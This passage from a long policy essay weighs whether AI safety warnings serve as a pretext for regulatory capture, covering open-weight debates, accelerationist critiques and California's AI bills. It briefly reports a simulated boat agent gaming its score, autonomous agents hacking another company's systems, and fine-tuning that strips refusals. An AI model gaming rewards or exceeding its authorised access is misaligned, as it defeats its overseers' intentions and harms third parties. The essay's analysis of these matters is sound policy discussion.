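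Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) set out the reasoning at length. Its 24 authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and research institutes. They considered requiring licenses to deploy frontier models, and perhaps to develop them, but only for the riskiest activities and not for the systems that existed then. One of their main worries was that models could spread quickly beyond their developers' control, which they called the Proliferation Problem. In February 2023 Meta had given researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them publicly. The paper calls open-sourcing an important public good, but suggests that developers hold back potentially dangerous models until they can show that deployment is safe. It also warns that regulation can strengthen incumbents and asks lawmakers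 to counteract this, for instance by subsidizing compliance for small companies.

In February 2024, Geoffrey Hinton went further and urged regulators to concentrate on keeping large language models closed, according to *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024). He said publishing them was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", because bad actors can fine-tune them (train them a little further for a new purpose). Hinton had not signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, because he didn't think slowing down would solve the problem. His proposal would therefore have stopped companies from giving their models away while letting companies with closed models carry on as before.

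### Howard, LeCun and Ng

Jeremy Howard, who helped invent the fine-tuning method behind modern language models, had given feedback on *Frontier AI Regulation* before it came out. He expanded his critique into an essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm, any more than a stationer can guarantee that a pen won't write a blackmail note. A state that insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the model itself from the public and allow only a narrow service built on it. The company's insiders can still study the full model, modify it and use it to build a better one, so their lead grows.

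Howard then considers two futures. If AI stops improving at some modest level, licensing is unnecessary and does tolerable damage. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing could leave a few companies, and whoever steals their models, stronger than any state. His case therefore gets stronger as AI gets more powerful, and it doesn't require anyone to have exaggerated the danger or had bad motives, although he mentions the authors' ties to OpenAI and Google. Of the four claims, he mainly argues that the remedies concentrate control.

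He weakened the essay by adding that "we have time", citing an estimate that the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 was below 1%. That estimate was hard to defend by the summer of 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model was behind advances on ten major open problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. But his main argument doesn't depend on the estimate, because it was about what happens if AI does become that powerful.

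In October 2023 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a joint winner of the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told the Financial Times that premature regulation would lead to regulatory capture in the name of safety. He blamed a "superiority complex" among companies that thought only they could be trusted with AI, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. On October 29, three days before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, he extended the accusation to individuals. He wrote on X that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying". Tangermann quotes the post in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*. LeCun said that they were attempting regulatory capture, and that if the fearmongering succeeded,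 a small number of companies would control AI.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team who once taught Altman, made a similar claim to the Australian Financial Review. LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* quotes him as saying that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Ng is claiming that the wish to avoid competition caused the fear, which is hard to reconcile with the timing. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in 2015, before OpenAI existed and long before it had open-source competitors. A company could still have used an existing fear to limit competition, but that is a weaker accusation than Ng's.

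Two days after LeCun's post, Hassabis denied seeking regulatory capture and said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. His denial proves little by itself, but he also gave his reasons. He described three kinds of risk: near-term harms such as deepfakes, misuse by bad actors, and loss of control over very capable systems. He wanted governments to start work on all three before the dangers were imminent. He also said misuse raised the question of who has access to these systems. He therefore disputed LeCun's account of his motive, but not the suggestion that he might favor restricting access.

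Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. His departure counts against Ng's story in his own case, since he gave up a position at one of the companies that supposedly profit from the fear, but not in the case of the executives who stayed. Bengio fears the same monopoly as LeCun, but he also opposes anarchy and doubts that wide release is a safe way to prevent a monopoly.

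### How a duty on publishers becomes a ban

Howard explained the mechanism more carefully a year later, using a California bill as an example. Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, distinguishes releasing a model, which means handing over its weights and code, from deploying it, which means running it as part of a product such as ChatGPT. His argument goes like this:

1. A law requires developers to show that a model is safe before they release it.
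2. A company that hosts its own model can try to comply, because it can filter requests, watch for abuse and cut off users.
3. A developer that publishes weights can do none of this afterward, because anyone can copy the file and run it privately.
4. The developer can't build lasting safeguards into the file either, because other people can cheaply train them out.
5. No publisher can meet the requirement, so above the threshold it works as a ban on open-weight models.
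6. Everyone else then reaches the best models through services hosted by a few companies.

Howard gives an example of how little training it takes to change a model's answers. Qwen 2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered that Taiwan had never been a country. Dolphin, a version fine-tuned in about 0.03% of the original training time, answered that Taiwan is a sovereign state. Many Western readers will prefer Dolphin's answer, but the same technique can remove a model's refusal to help with a weapon.

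Whether the law works as a ban depends on what it requires developers to show. If it requires a guarantee against misuse, Howard is right that nobody who publishes weights can give one. If it only requires them to run certain tests and publish the results, an open-weight developer can comply as easily as anyone. A law between these two could forbid release only when testers find that the model, with its safeguards removed, would substantially help someone make a biological weapon, which would ban some open models and allow the rest. LeCun's prediction that regulation would wipe out open-source AI fits a law that requires a guarantee but not the other two kinds, and both Altman and *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed exempting less capable models.

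The exemption might protect less than it seems to, however, because an open model that uses an ordinary amount of compute a few years from now may exceed a threshold written today. Altman told the senators that a compute threshold would have to change. If it didn't, it would eventually cover much of the open-source community he wanted to spare.

The concentration also has causes other than licensing. Howard himself put the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at about $100 million, and listed Google's data and custom chips as other forces that favor the largest companies. Only a few organizations could afford to train such a model, with or without a license. But the law would remove the chance that one of them, such as Meta in 2023, might give its model to everybody else. That would be a serious loss for users who can't train a frontier model.

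### Weights that nobody can recall

The usual reply to Howard starts from the same facts. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Amodei has argued that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. A company that hosts its model can instead switch it off within hours if it turns out to be dangerous. Supporters of open weights like them for the same reason, because no company can take them away.

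Howard would regulate the deployment of AI models but not their release. A bank or hospital that used a model badly would then be liable for the harm, as it is for its other conduct. This is a sensible rule for banks and hospitals, which can be found and made to pay damages, but it does little about the criminals and hostile governments that worry Anderljung and colleagues, because such actors would download the weights and ignore the rule. Howard admits that someone could always remove an open system's safeguards, and that regulation "can't actually control what people do".

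His better answer is that openness helps defenders more than attackers, because most people aren't malicious and experts in computer security or biology could use powerful open models to find and fix weaknesses. This may often be true of software, where a defender can distribute a patch quickly. Amodei doubts that it holds in biology. In Anthropic's statement on open weights, he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon from easily obtained materials, while a defense would take years even if everything went well. If he is right, giving both sides the same model helps the attacker more.

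That disagreement can be tested, at least in part, and testing before release costs little compared with a ban. Suppose that a model is dangerous with probability p, that a few months of tests would reveal the danger with probability d, that publishing a dangerous model would do harm H, and that the delay costs the public benefits B. Then the delay is worth it if

p × d × H > B

If p is 1% and d is one half (both numbers are only illustrative), the harm would have to be more than 200 times the benefits lost through the delay. The harm from a pandemic would easily exceed that, but the harm from a rise in spam probably wouldn't. The inequality doesn't justify keeping every powerful model closed forever, because the benefits lost would keep growing while further tests revealed less and less.

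Howard replies that concentrated power is also hard to reverse. A licensing board that decides who may build the most powerful technology would attract people who want power, and companies that profit from the rules would defend them for decades. He compares this with leaded gasoline, which was so profitable that it stayed on sale long after people knew lead was poisonous. The comparison supports his point that profitable mistakes are hard to undo, but lawmakers did eventually get rid of leaded gasoline, and they can't do the same with a published file. But if AI gave its owners the power Howard describes, they might prevent the repeal of the licensing rules, which would make that mistake permanent too.

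### Executives, scientists and Sutton

LeCun addressed his post to Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose alternatives to openness he thought would lead to disaster. According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he thought their mistake was to give corporate lobbyists ammunition. He didn't accuse them of lobbying. His argument fits Yandle's theory, with the three scientists as the Baptists and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as the bootleggers.

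Even if LeCun is right about the executives, the scientists have no reason to keep quiet about a danger they believe is real, though they do have reason to be careful about the remedies they propose. Hinton's call to keep large models closed would have benefited companies with closed models, whatever his motives.

Sutton's version is less specific about who is responsible. LeCun names three executives and describes what they are doing, so readers can compare his accusation with what their companies ask of lawmakers. Unlike Sutton, he also wants AI systems that stay "under our control", supports regulation of products, and expects machines that surpass humans in most areas to work as people's assistants. He argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. A reader who finds AI succession repugnant can therefore accept all of LeCun's claims about monopoly.

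### What the accusers had at stake

When LeCun accused Meta's competitors, Meta was giving its Llama models away. The Decoder suggests that Meta may have wanted them to become an operating system for AI applications, as Android is for phones, so that it could earn money from additional services and benefit from developers who used its standard. Licensing rules that made open release impossible would have ruined that plan. Meta also lobbied on state AI bills. The same article defends LeCun's sincerity on the grounds that he was eminent enough to choose his employer and may have started the open-model strategy himself. This defense is plausible, and it applies equally to a safety researcher who joins Anthropic because of the company's views.

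LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 and started AMI Labs, which builds AI systems meant to learn how the physical world works. He has kept accusing executives since then, which suggests that he was doing more than repeating Meta's line. In 2023 he accused them of wanting protection from competitors, but he now accuses them of hype. In May 2026 he told people not to listen to chief executives who predict mass unemployment, because they have a "vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell" (Angelo, 2026, *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*). LeCun's new company also gains if customers and investors think the large language models those executives sell are overrated, although he had thought so for years before he founded it.

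Ng and Howard have smaller stakes. Ng runs a fund that creates AI startups, which can save money by building on free models. Howard's best-known invention is a method for adapting a model, which requires access to the model's weights.

### The rival statements of summer 2026

Altman had stopped asking for licensing by then. Fortune (2025) contrasts his 2023 proposal with his Senate appearance in May 2025, when he praised American innovation and urged Congress not to "make a silly mistake". If OpenAI had wanted licensing mainly to keep out rivals, it should have wanted it more as those rivals improved. Altman's change of position is therefore some evidence against LeCun's account of OpenAI's motive, though perhaps not much, because Washington had lost interest in regulation and asking for it had become pointless.

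Amodei and Hassabis moved the other way. On June 10, 2026, Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block models that pose unacceptable risks (Fiegerman, *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Be Able to Block New Models*, 2026). On July 14, Hassabis proposed a standards body funded by industry and overseen by the federal government. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) says he modeled it on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. The proposed body's reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become binding.

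Then Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, reached the level of the frontier. Some US officials considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, according to PPC Land, and observers accused Anthropic of favoring a ban to protect its business. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who warned of regulatory capture. Within a week, four executives had taken public positions:

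| Executive | Position in late July 2026 | Company's main interest |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Open models give American developers and cyber defenders more tools | Sells chips to nearly everyone who trains or runs models |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | No ban on open weights, but mandatory testing, tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation | Sells access to closed models |
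| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Wide access to "personal superintelligence" guards against control by a few companies and governments | Has published open models and has billions of users |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Support for open models, and government tools for slowing the frontier in an emergency | Sells closed models and has published an open one |

Each of these positions suits the company behind it, so pointing this out reveals little about sincerity. Huang would sell more chips if open models were widespread, and fewer under the export controls that Amodei wants. Anthropic would gain from a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had complained to the Senate that Alibaba was doing this to its models on a huge scale.

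Companies were also no longer divided along the old lines. Huang's effort produced a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which grew from 25 signatory companies to 77 organizations in a few days. Google and OpenAI signed it, although LeCun had accused the leaders of Google DeepMind and OpenAI of trying to eliminate open source. Anthropic didn't sign. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions, according to The State of AI, and a company can agree with that while wanting restrictions later. OpenAI's spokesperson described open source as part of a national framework that the company had not spelled out. Altman's support for openness therefore committed him to very little, and so did his support for an emergency brake, which he wanted the government to control.

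Amodei wrote in his statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models as a category, and that a ban wouldn't address his most serious national security concerns. He agreed with the letter that open models can widen access and competition, but not that they necessarily make AI safer, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). His testing rule would apply to all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and exempt weaker ones from startups and universities. Anthropic would have to obey it too, which counts slightly in his favor, but the export controls and the distillation crackdown would mostly burden other companies.

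But a rule that treats open and closed models alike on paper may not do so in practice. A hosted model might pass a test because filters block dangerous requests. An equally capable model that is about to be published might fail, because a careful tester would examine it without its safeguards, which any user could remove. If the government can then block its release, Howard's mechanism operates, but only for models that fail. The difference in treatment would reflect a real difference in risk, but it would still leave the most capable models with companies that sell access to them. Supporters of the rule should admit this effect, and opponents should say what they would do with an open model that failed.

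Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, published *All Watched Over* the same month, after a discussion with Altman, though he says the views are his own. He accepts that the risks are real but rejects the idea that only the government and a few labs should have advanced AI. He takes as his model the hobbyists of the 1970s, who hated IBM's mainframes and helped bring about the personal computer. His political argument also doesn't accuse anyone of inventing a threat. There were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, and the National Security Agency was pursuing real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance, but Barak thinks that in hindsight the loss of liberty wasn't worth it.

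This argument is more persuasive than the claim that Altman or Amodei is pretending, because it would hold even if both men were sincere and correct about the danger. It helps less in deciding whether to publish a particular model. The government could dismiss McCarthy's investigators and restrict the agency's surveillance when the public changed its mind, but a developer who regrets publishing a model can't get the copies back. Barak wants society to invest in safeguards and be empirical about the risks and the remedies, which in practice means somebody has to test models before developers release them.

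## The accelerationist accusation, from Marc Andreessen to the White House

Accelerationists distrust whoever would do that testing, because they suspect that the people who would slow AI down want to control it. They want AI to advance quickly, whereas Howard and LeCun mainly wanted to keep AI models in the public's hands. The best-known version of this accusation comes from the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz backs AI startups.

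### Andreessen's cartel

Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023) applied Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" model to AI. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI may kill everyone. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from startups and open-source competitors. He says the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive, so on his account power goes to companies.

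Andreessen's evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act, which was also one of Peltzman's examples. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were too big to fail, and those banks are now much larger, although some of the growth came before the law, when JPMorgan Chase took over Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual in 2008. Andreessen says the pattern holds "even when the Baptists are right", so the pattern is no reason to think AI is safe. He cites no bill or lobbying record on AI.

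Andreessen needs a separate argument that the danger is unreal, and his is that AI is code that people own and control, has no goals, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also asks, fairly, what observation would prove the pessimists wrong. The toaster comparison is less convincing, because software can do damage whether or not it is alive or has goals. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, swarms of autonomous agents created by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems.

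Andreessen then offers three explanations of why people believe in the danger anyway. He says some builders of AI confess guilt to claim credit for its importance, some people are paid to worry, and others have joined an apocalyptic cult. These can't all explain the same person, since a cult member believes the prophecy. The remark about pay stretches Yandle's term, because a safety researcher may earn the same salary whether or not a rule passes. A salary is still a reason to discount testimony somewhat, and so are Andreessen's investments in AI startups. Alan Jacobs, a critic who published Andreessen's essay with his own marginal notes, followed one of the essay's links to examples of people "paid to attack AI" and found Stanford researchers who had reported benefits as well as concerns.

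The essay also argues that AI safety efforts would give power to censors. Andreessen says that governments and activists first persuaded social media companies to suppress plainly terrible content and then kept demanding more, and he expects the same of AI alignment. Fortune (2023) highlighted this comparison, which later became the main conservative version of the charge. It rests on his prediction that AI will be "the control layer for everything in the world". If he is right, it matters a great deal who sets the rules for AI, but the consequences of such a system failing also matter, and his comparison of AI to a toaster does little to help predict them.

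Andreessen also does not object to concentrated power in general. His plan ends with governments, companies and scientists working together to drive Western AI to "absolute global dominance" over China.

### Verdon's argument from variety

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who used to work on quantum computing at Google, developed the accusation into a theory. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) reports that he helped start the effective accelerationism movement, or e/acc, under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, and that Forbes identified him in December 2023. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he calls safety "the perfect cover for centralization of power". He fears a cartel of large AI companies and the government, and wants a "separation of AI and state".

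This is more cautious than it sounds, because Verdon added that he wasn't calling safety work corrupt now, only saying that it could become so. He is predicting what will happen once powerful people take up the safety argument. He reasons that no amount of control makes anyone completely safe. A system that is 99.9999% safe could always have another nine, and each nine would justify more surveillance. That is a good objection to anyone who refuses to accept any risk, but regulators in other fields accept some. People still fly in airplanes that could be made slightly safer at ten times the price.

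The theory behind this appeared in July 2022, in notes that Verdon published as Beff, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He argues there that central authorities can't steer a society well, because they work from crude models and never see everything that is going on. If the people at the top become corrupt, the whole system fails. They also suppress variety to make society easier to control, and a society needs variety to adapt. For this last step he cites a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which he states as

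rate of change of average fitness ∝ variance in fitness

so that a population in which everyone is equally fit stops improving.

But fitness in Fisher's theorem means success at leaving descendants, so whatever copies itself well will spread, whether it is a parasite or a useful invention. And variety protects a society only from failures that stay local. Verdon compares variety to error correction in quantum computers, which spreads information over many parts so that damage to one doesn't destroy it. Suppose instead that each AI developer has an independent 1% chance (an invented figure) of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone. Humanity's chance of surviving is 99% with one developer, but about 37% with a hundred (0.99 to the hundredth power). Having more developers therefore reduces the danger from a corrupt chief executive but increases the danger from an engineered plague. Much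 of the quarrel between e/acc and its opponents is about which kind of failure to expect.

Verdon's main evidence was the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and the company nearly collapsed. He blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and that many AI safety advocates come from. The episode shows that a few people could endanger a leading AI company. But OpenAI had become important without any license, and the board failed to keep Altman out for more than a few days.

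Verdon would hold anyone who deploys an AI system liable for what it does, instead of regulating AI. He expects customers to avoid unreliable products and independent auditors to emerge to meet their needs. This could work well for harms to customers. But the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic may never have bought the product, and small companies can't pay for large disasters. Verdon's company, Extropic, which designs a new kind of chip for AI, had raised $14.1 million in seed funding. It gains if AI grows quickly and if buyers dislike depending on Nvidia, which he described to Fridman as a point of failure.

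His suspicion is older than the licensing proposals of 2023. diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) records an online talk from that March, two months before Altman testified to the Senate. In it, he recalled that the founders of e/acc had bonded while "ripping on" effective altruists, AI safety and people who "seek to control our lives". Like Sutton, he is relaxed about AI succession. The notes declare no particular allegiance to biological life, although he told Fridman that he expects people to augment themselves with AI and live alongside it.

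### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the software company Palantir, thinks the power will go to a world government. Reason (2025) quotes leaked lectures in which he says the modern Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He says the Antichrist's "legionnaires" include the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI will kill everyone. Thiel says the Antichrist will take power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. USC Dornsife interprets Thiel's Antichrist as a global authoritarian system, not a single person.

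Most of Thiel's evidence is scripture and literature. The Hoover Institution's summary of an earlier interview mentions Cardinal Newman and the fiction of Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson. Reason points to the kind of evidence a historian would want, Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how emergencies make governments grow. Thiel doesn't cite Higgs explicitly, but that history is the best support for his view.

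Thiel's view assumes very little bad faith. In a passage that Arc quotes, he says that "we're all scared to death" of sleepwalking into Armageddon, and that frightened people don't examine the peace they are offered. In his account, the frightened people are sincere, and someone else gains the power. But warning of catastrophe is a poor sign for identifying that person, because an honest person who saw a catastrophe coming would warn of it too. The New Republic's *What's Up With Peter Thiel's Obsession With the Antichrist?* makes this point by applying the checklist to Thiel himself, who lectures about the apocalypse and helped found Palantir.

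Thiel also overstates what people who warn about AI ask for. *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, a sympathetic essay by Lonsdale, quotes him as calling one-world governance the "default political solution" to existential risks. Altman asked the Senate for a national agency, and Hassabis proposed an American standards body. International inspectors have enforced a ban on chemical weapons since 1997 without a world government. A worldwide halt to AI development would need stronger powers than that, so Thiel's worry applies more to Yudkowsky than to most of the people who warn about AI.

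### Clark's fear and Sacks's accusation

In October 2025, the accusation came from inside the White House and was aimed at Anthropic. On October 13, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he had given in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are usually clothes on a chair, but this time, he said, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

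Clark called himself an optimist about how far AI would go and also "deeply afraid". He gave two main reasons for his fear. The first was that AI systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend. He and Amodei had seen this in 2016, when a simulated racing boat kept spinning in circles and setting itself on fire because that scored more points than finishing the race. The second was that AI had begun to write parts of the code for its own successors.

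Clark's requests were mild. He wanted developers to listen to labor groups, religious leaders and the public, and he wanted the public to force companies to share data on jobs, monitor their effects on mental health and publish details about misaligned systems. He didn't mention licenses or limits on open models. One passage better fits the story told by accusers such as Thiel. Clark observed that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", predicted that some crisis would come, and wanted policy ideas ready for it. But a fire chief might say the same about building codes, and the policy Clark wanted ready was disclosure.

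The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI czar, responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quotes him as calling the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", which completes the pretext charge.

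Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things and would have preferred a federal standard, but Congress was slow. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and said they might prevent an overreaction like the one against nuclear power.

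Over the following week, Reid Hoffman, the investor who co-founded LinkedIn, defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). On October 21, Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, listed the company's work with the government, including a $200 million agreement with the Department of War. He denied any wish to harm startups, pointing out that tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. This answers only part of the accusation, because some startups train their own models and compete with Anthropic instead of building applications on its model.

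### Was Anthropic behind the state laws?

Sacks's claim about the states is easier to check than his claim about motive. The best evidence for the first is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it". Anthropic had also opposed a federal proposal to block state AI laws for ten years. So Anthropic did help advance state regulation when others in the industry did not.

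The claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" needs much more evidence. The Senate removed the ten-year block by a vote of 99 to 1, a margin that one company's influence can't explain. Not every senator necessarily liked the state bills, but support for letting states act extended far beyond Anthropic and into Sacks's own party. States were also legislating on matters that had little to do with the dangers Clark described. Colorado, for example, passed a law in 2024 about discrimination by automated systems.

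Some people who shared Sacks's fear of regulatory capture supported SB 53. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, worries that AI interests will capture regulators, and he opposed an earlier California bill in 2024. But newer reasoning models impressed him, and he supported SB 53 the following year, according to an interview by Wiblin. His change of mind can be explained without Anthropic's lobbying.

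The claim about startups is the weakest. SB 53 exempts any company with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei says that Anthropic proposed an early version of the exemption. Yandle's bootlegger would not have proposed a clause that spared competitors, although sparing the smallest ones is only weak evidence, as with Altman's exemption in 2023. Any advantage the law gives Anthropic is over other large developers that had published less about safety, and those companies can afford the paperwork.

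Anthropic's preference for one federal standard doesn't clear it of seeking regulatory capture either, because a single regulator is easier to capture than fifty. But this is a weak argument for Sacks to use, since the administration he served also wanted one national policy. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about whether states should have to wait for that policy instead of regulating AI themselves.

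In August 2026 Sacks called Amodei's approach "hubristic" and again described it as regulatory capture, according to Fortune (2026). Another critic in the same article complained that Amodei was turning the public against AI, increasing opposition to data centers and making business harder for AI companies. If so, the warnings were hurting Anthropic's business too, which is some evidence that they were sincere.

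### The conservative version of September 2026

The charge reached many more people the next month. Barrett describes neighbors in suburban New Jersey asking their congresswoman about self-improving machines. They had read about OpenAI's agents, about an Anthropic report on criminals and foreign groups using its models to design bombs and pathogens, and about a former Anthropic employee who said the company's products could destroy humankind by 2030. On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace.

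The next day Mollie Hemingway of The Federalist, a conservative magazine, told Fox News Sunday that the leading AI "oligarchs" were aligned with the Democrats. She said they wanted control after Trump left office for the sake of "ongoing censorship and control" (LaChance, 2026, *Mollie Hemingway*). She accepted that worrying about AI was legitimate, but said that seeing "a massive op like this" made her wonder about the motive. She also said that if Amodei believed his own warnings, he could act on them, because he ran the company.

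Not all the oligarchs fit her description. Elon Musk, who owned an AI company, had worked for Trump's administration, and in July the leading executives had publicly disagreed about open models and testing. An operation to frighten the public would also have had to include the hacking by OpenAI's agents, which was bad publicity for OpenAI. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so any regulator that Congress created in 2026 would have started out under his appointees, which people planning to censor his supporters would be unlikely to want. Her point about Amodei is better, but he can slow down only Anthropic, not its competitors.

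Other conservative writers took up parts of the argument. Hammer (2026), in *A.I. moral panic demands leadership, not pandering*, complained that industry leaders fan a moral panic about their own product, the same diagnosis Andreessen made in 2023. Strom (2026), in *The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies*, objected that AI companies were paying for their own would-be regulator. Barrett, who is not a conservative ally of these writers, also thinks people shouldn't take AI executives' apocalyptic talk at face value and calls it misdirection, though he finds the public's fear understandable.

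The Foundation for Freedom Online published the most detailed conservative version of the accusation, *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), on September 21. It compares AI safety to what the group calls the censorship industry, the experts and organizations that fought disinformation on social media. It warns against proposals to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. It argues that companies pay for evaluations, evaluators publicize alarming results, philanthropists subsidize journalists who report them, and the resulting fear gives the evaluators more power.

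Its main example is Aviv Ovadya. In 2021 he sent Facebook's Oversight Board alternatives to banning Donald Trump's account or simply restoring it, including delaying Trump's posts for seven days and making readers answer comprehension questions before they saw certain content. In May 2023 OpenAI appointed him to a committee for a program that gave ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public help set AI rules. The 2021 proposals were paternalistic, and anyone who dislikes them may reasonably ask what Ovadya wants from AI. But advising on those grants is a different job from inspecting a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and one person's career doesn't establish a whole field's purpose.

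The group also attacks METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, because its chief executive has favored open borders and because it works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. The chief executive's views on immigration have no bearing on whether a model can write a working cyberattack. Federal funding was also weak evidence of a partisan plot against Trump in 2026, when he ran the federal government.

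Strom and the foundation have a stronger argument about who pays evaluators. Before the 2008 crisis, the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them, and many of the ratings were far too generous. Evaluators who depend on Anthropic or OpenAI for money and access could have the same conflict of interest. It would usually lead them to understate a danger, however, because a client wants permission to release its product. Congress could charge every large developer a fee and let someone other than the developer choose the evaluator. It could also address much of the worry about censorship by limiting the tests to named harms, such as biological weapons and attacks on computer networks, and excluding political opinions. Andreessen would reply that the list will grow, and given the history he describes, opponents are entitled to ask that the law itself state that limit.

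Political bias had been part of the quarrel from the beginning. Sacks had also accused Anthropic of making "woke AI", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Amodei cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found Anthropic's main model at the time less biased than most competitors' models. Blocking safety laws wouldn't stop a company from training a model to favor one party, though, because it can do that without any such law.

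### Trump's hoax and the government's own power

On September 14 Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. The word implies deliberate deception, not just exaggeration. He didn't hold to that position for long. On October 4 he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19, Bloomberg reported, he said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

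Trump had changed his mind about the danger, or at least how he spoke about it, but he still opposed strict regulation about as much as before. These positions are consistent, since a person can think that a danger is real and that the proposed laws are bad. But the word "hoax" no longer had a defender in the White House, where it had mattered most.

The administration's conduct is awkward for people who fear a cartel of companies and the state. The ten-year block on state laws offered no federal alternative. It would have freed developers from some control, but it would also have left Washington as the only government able to impose any. Then, in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. Lawfare later described the government's arrangements for new models as a de facto licensing system. Many accelerationists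 had supported this administration, but it did not maintain the separation of AI and state that Verdon advocated.

Sacks may still be right about Anthropic, and none of this shows that he personally wanted the June order. He had his own interests as an investor defending the startup economy from a government office, so he is no more neutral than Amodei. But the order weakens the assumption that central control over AI comes from safety laws and that defeating those laws prevents it, because the government took control of two models without a new licensing law. A statute could at least have set out beforehand what a developer had to do, who would decide, and where the developer could appeal.

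## California's AI safety bills: who lobbied and who would pay

California's legislature twice passed an AI safety bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. The bills test the pretext charge better than speeches do because companies had to take sides on particular clauses, often in signed letters. If safety rules are a tool of the largest AI companies, those companies should have backed the bills, and smaller firms should have faced most of the cost.

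### What the bills required

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote both bills. The first, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

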